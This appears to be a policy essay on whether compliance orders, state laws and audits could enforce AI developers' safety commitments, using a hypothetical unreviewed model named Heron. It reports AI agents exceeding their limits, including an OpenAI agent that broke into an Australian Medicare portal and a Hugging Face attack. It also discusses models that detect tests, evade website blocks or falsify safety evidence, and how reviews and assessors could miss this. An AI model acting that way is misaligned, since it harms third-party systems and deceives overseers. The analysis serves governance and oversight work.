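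*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to require monitoring systems and secure testing environments and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled Californians.

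OpenAI argues that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. This matters to whether the remedy should cover the whole industry, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September he was also examining its rival Anthropic. The argument is a weaker answer to the allegation that OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. None of these cases appears to have produced an order, a fine or a settlement yet.

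### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

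Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be covered. Because developers write their own frameworks, they could reduce the risk of a penalty by promising less.

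Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, as was the definition of a covered incident under the 2020 order. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require a report.

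Unlike Facebook's order, SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who work on safety risks report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. Developers must pass those reports to officers and directors every quarter. The law also protects these employees from retaliation if they go to the attorney general. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028, while California's SB 53 only requires developers to explain how they use outside evaluators. California passed separate laws on AI auditors in 2026.

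President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so companies still have to comply with these laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

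The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The experts would answer to the regulator instead of the company, much as Megan Gray proposed for the FTC's privacy assessments. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. It calls for a safety framework, clear responsibility for risk among managers and directors, and outside evaluation of models in many cases. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in another way that it does. The Commission does not appear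 to have fined any developer under these powers.

### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Trump. It commits their companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all of which also appear in the 2020 order. CBS News described it as a voluntary "statement of principles". No regulator can sue to enforce the accord itself, and a company that ignored it would owe no penalty.

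The next day the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI developers. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the inquiry covered OpenAI and others and was likely to escalate. It does not appear to have led to a complaint or settlement so far. An inquiry imposes no compliance program, but Facebook's 2020 order also began with an inquiry.

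The table sorts these measures by their legal force and by which of the five parts of the 2020 order they contain.

| Measure | Legal force | Program parts | Enforced by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid order | Ordered, by consent | All five, but the assessor covers only data security and the board only receives reports | No public case; the company has closed |
| OpenAI's conditions | Negotiated agreement | Board committee that can halt releases; regulator receives notices and holds meetings | No; California sued on other grounds |
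| SB 53 (California) | Statutory | Product review; regulator; directors receive staff reports | No public case |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Statutory | Product review; regulator | Not yet in force |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Statutory | Assessor, through yearly audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| California's auditor laws | Statutory | Assessor | No public case |
| EU AI Act | Statutory, with a voluntary code | Product review; regulator; the code adds responsible managers, board oversight and outside evaluators | No public fine |
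| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls; board committee; assessor | Not enforceable |
| FTC inquiry | Investigation | None | Still under way |

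## Whether the same machinery would catch a broken AI safety commitment

On 18 November 2026, two days after California sued it, OpenAI described how it controls the risks of its most capable models. A model starts in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in sandboxes, computing environments that limit what it can reach. Employees may then use it for work, and OpenAI may later release it to the public. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits OpenAI to "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage".

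If a judge ordered OpenAI to run a compliance program modeled on the 2020 order and made the safety review one of its terms, the program should have a fair chance of catching a breach of this promise. The promise resembles Facebook's privacy review and is more specific than most safety commitments.

### A model that skips its review

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI's researchers build a model called Heron. In February reviewers test it and approve it for employees, on condition that monitoring software checks everything Heron does with tools such as a web browser. In March the training team trains Heron for two more weeks on long tasks and swaps the new version into the system employees use. The team considers this an update, so nobody asks for a review. But the extra training has made Heron more persistent, and it now looks for ways around websites that block its requests. OpenAI has broken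 its promise to review newly trained versions before they go from research to employees.

The February review leaves a record of the tests, the results, the decision and, if the order copied Part VII, any known safeguard that OpenAI rejected, but the March update leaves no record. A rule like Facebook's, which covers modified products, would require a second review, but reviewers see only what teams submit. Because each version of a model is a separate file, OpenAI could compare the versions running on its servers with those its reviewers approved. That is far easier than Facebook's task of tracing personal data through thousands of systems, but the new order would have to require the comparison.

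The February approval could also be wrong even though the file is complete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes AI as a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If Heron behaved well because it recognized a test, careful reviewers would still have approved it. Privacy reviewers rarely face this problem. Running Partners, for example, would not have hidden its routes more carefully during a review.

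In April the executive in charge of internal tools has to sign a sub-certification that every model in use has passed its review. He asks his team leaders, and the one responsible for Heron remembers the February approval and says yes, so the signature proves only that he asked. If the form required a list of every running version with the date of its review, he would see the missing review before signing.

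OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then certifies compliance based on the sub-certifications and a quarterly summary of reviews. The summary covers only reviews that took place, so a skipped review doesn't appear in it. His certification is false, which would help the government in a suit for penalties, but he has committed no crime because he believes it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but in November the company wrote only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. The committee might not see a decision about a model that only employees use, and nobody made such a decision in March. The committee's minutes would show, at most, that OpenAI approved Heron in February.

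Whether the assessor finds the missing review depends on which list it samples from. Suppose employees used 60 model versions during the period and the assessor examines ten. If it picks from the reviews, it can't find the March version, which has no review. If it picks from the versions that actually ran, it has a one in six chance of finding it, and checking all 60 against the reviews would certainly reveal the gap. If the assessor does this work only near the end of a two-year cycle, OpenAI may already have retired Heron.

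The regulator could demand the same records on 14 days' notice, but nothing has given it a reason to, though an employee might. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels its staff can use to report breaches of its policy, and gave them a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. A Heron engineer who wasn't sure whether an update needed a review could use such a channel without accusing anyone.

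If nobody speaks up, the breach will probably be discovered only when Heron does something that outsiders notice. Investigators could then quickly establish what went wrong from the February file, the missing March review and the two false statements.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

A real OpenAI agent did something similar in June 2026 while researching medical spending for the company without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

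The agent found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. This happened early on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in California). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

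OpenAI found the breach only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had led it to search records of billions of past test and training runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, Australian time. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The company had taken up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the discovery on 11 August and the whole delay at 84 days, a day longer, probably because of the time difference between the two countries.

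OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and the agency's staff opened it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Marles had met Altman about a week before OpenAI sent the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

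If the incident rules in the 2020 order or California's SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have faced these deadlines:

| Rule | Deadline, counted from 12 August | Would the breach have qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 order: 30 days from confirmation | 11 September | No, because no outside party misused the data of 500 or more of the company's users |
| SB 53: 15 days from discovery | 27 August | Probably not, because it injured nobody and, as far as is known, the agent evaded the portal's controls and not OpenAI's monitoring |
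| SB 53: 24 hours, when death or serious injury is imminent | 13 August | No |

OpenAI's email would have met a 30-day deadline, though perhaps only on the last day, and it came two weeks after California's 15-day deadline. The definitions matter more than the deadlines, because probably neither law would have required a report. Reports under both laws also go to an American authority, so a company could comply without telling the Australians whose server its agent had entered.

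Neither deadline covers the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, which made up most of the delay. A deadline that starts when a company confirms an incident gives it no reason to look harder for incidents, and some reason to investigate slowly. But when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, he said it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said that OpenAI now notified affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

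A much faster rule has a drawback too. If an automated search of two billion runs flagged one in a million, a company required to report every suspicion would send 2,000 notices. Services Australia took a day and a half to open one. A sensible rule might require the company to give the affected organization an early warning when an agent has entered a system without permission, and to send a regulator a fuller report later.

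Australia plans to require something of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reporting would cover misaligned behavior as well as cyber incidents. Such a rule could apply to the portal breach without requiring an injury. The length of the reporting period is still undecided. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting and acknowledged that they currently notify victims at their own discretion.

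### Why the model may carry over

AI developers can keep better records than Facebook could. OpenAI reconstructed what one agent had done almost two months earlier, down to the test file it left on a server, while Facebook's advertising engineers couldn't say where much of their data had gone. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. An order could require such logs and bar a company from deleting them, just as Facebook's order bars it from deleting documents that call its compliance into question. Apple's internal documents decided the Epic case, which they couldn't have done if they had been deleted before a judge asked for them.

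Safety commitments are also public statements, so the law on deception already covers them. OpenAI wrote in November that its monitoring covers "all internal deployments that use tools". A single unmonitored deployment of that kind would make the statement untrue, and a court wouldn't have to decide what a "reasonable" safety program looks like. The FTC punished Google over Safari within a year because it could similarly compare what Google had said with what it did. The threat of penalties might lead companies to promise less, but an order could hold them to promises they had already made.

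Outside access may be more useful here than in privacy. An assessor at Meta has to work out from the company's own systems where data went, whereas an assessor with access to Heron can repeat a test as often as it likes. If Heron gets around a website block in 1% of attempts, a test of 100 attempts would miss the behavior about 37% of the time, and a test of 1,000 would almost never miss it. Microsoft's technical committee found errors in the company's documents through similar direct testing. The regulator could also have a second team repeat some of the work, as in the Gujarat experiment.

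These arguments are strongest for commitments about what a company does, such as running a review or keeping a monitor switched on. They are weaker for commitments to keep a risk low, because the assessor would need to judge the risk itself.

### Why it may not

Many important AI safety commitments have no fixed test. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of highly capable models "make a strong argument" that the models won't sabotage human efforts or help people cause catastrophic harm. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. Anthropic leaves this flexibility because nobody can specify today which tests will matter for models that don't yet exist. But a court asked to enforce a duty to make a strong argument would have no fixed test to apply, the problem that defeated the FTC in the LabMD case.

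Companies can also rewrite their commitments. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. At the 2026 pace, an assessor covering two years would have to judge the company against about 20 versions. OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026, after its model Astra neared the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Rewriting a framework doesn't necessarily weaken it, and the Hugging Face attack was a good reason to change the rules.

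In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a major promise. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now sets public goals that it calls "not hard commitments" and promises to grade itself against them. It argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The blogger thezvi responded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

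An order that held the company to its pause promise would protect the people who relied on it, but it would bind one company while its competitors kept developing their models, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. A judge could instead make binding only the duties that don't depend on competitors, such as reviewing each version, keeping logs and publishing risk reports, and require notice before the company weakened anything else. The company could then drop the pause promise after giving notice, even though that commitment matters most if a model turns out to be dangerous.

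The 2020 order's schedule is also too slow. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the critical cyber level on 1 September 2026, and by 18 November it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. An assessor reporting every two years would mostly describe models that the company had replaced. Judges have set shorter intervals elsewhere, and Google's technical committee reports every three months at first, so this problem is the easiest to fix. But more frequent assessments need more assessors, and the people best able to judge a frontier model often work for a company that builds one. A one-year ban on joining a developer afterward, like the one proposed for Google's committee, would deter some of them from taking the job.

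OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin, so a company racing its rivals has a reason to narrow what it monitors. An assessor would have to check repeatedly whether the company had done so.

AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence about their own safety, which would make that evidence harder to verify. Anthropic's policy describes a point at which models do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to falsify it. A privacy assessor who distrusts a manager's statement can examine the database, but someone assessing an AI system may need to determine whether the model wrote or altered the test results, and whether an AI tool used to check them can be trusted. The 2020 order's ban on relying primarily on managers' assertions would not address this, because the managers might be as misled as the assessor.

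The most serious objection is that orders come only after a failure. The FTC imposed Facebook's first program after an alleged deception, and the much stronger 2020 order after alleged breaches of the first. Users lost privacy in the meantime, but Facebook could still improve its conduct afterward. If an AI developer's first serious failure helped someone make a biological weapon, an order would come too late for the victims. This is a strong reason to put compliance duties in statutes that apply from the start, as California and the EU have begun to do, and to use orders for companies that break them.

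Defenders of compliance orders can reply that early failures are often small, so a regulator that could impose a program after one would not have to wait for a catastrophe. The agent that entered the Medicare portal, for example, took no personal records, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards. But Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics said the access broke no current law.

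### Proposals for AI audits and compliance functions

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposes a practice from corporate governance: an internal audit team that tests whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board instead of to the managers it examines. At OpenAI, such a team could compare Heron's running versions with its reviews every week. Schuett accepts that the team would slow work down, that senior managers could capture it, and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognize bad practices. Internal reports can also be false, as Joe Sullivan's were at Uber.

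*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer examine whether a developer follows its own framework, which is close to what the FTC's assessors do. The paper sets out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who does the review, what the reviewer sees and how much the public learns. It also discusses drawbacks, including cost, damage to the company's reputation and leaks of sensitive information. Such a review would catch the missing Heron review if the reviewer tested conduct, but it would not judge whether the framework itself was adequate. A company with weak commitments could pass easily, as Google and Facebook did when PwC tested controls that the companies had written themselves.

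Brundage and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to have deep access to confidential information, so they can verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. Their four "assurance levels" run from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They acknowledge that the highest levels depend on unfinished technical work, and that the supply of auditors has to grow quickly without losing quality. Even an audit at the lowest level might have found the unreviewed Heron, if it took place in the right months.

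Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu identified the main danger of such schemes in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They argue that without clear standards for what auditors examine and whom they answer to, an audit can make a harmful system look acceptable. The danger grows when passing an audit brings legal protection. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-licensed private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defense in some injury suits. Certifiers would compete for the business of the companies they certify, and a lenient certificate could then defeat a victim's claim. Megan Gray's recommendation that the FTC state plainly that an assessment doesn't protect a company would avoid this problem, though supporters of the bill could argue that companies need a reward for opening themselves to scrutiny.

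Australia is considering the opposite incentive. HeadTopics reports that Australian government departments will examine a criminal offense of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Prosecutors might not have to show what an executive knew, which was the main obstacle to punishing a false certification. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Australia's similar offense for foreign bribery lets a company defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent the crime. If the AI offense includes that defense, courts will have to decide whether a compliance program worked or only existed on paper. Records such as Heron's list of versions would help them decide, but a company that never compared the list with its reviews might still call its procedures adequate.
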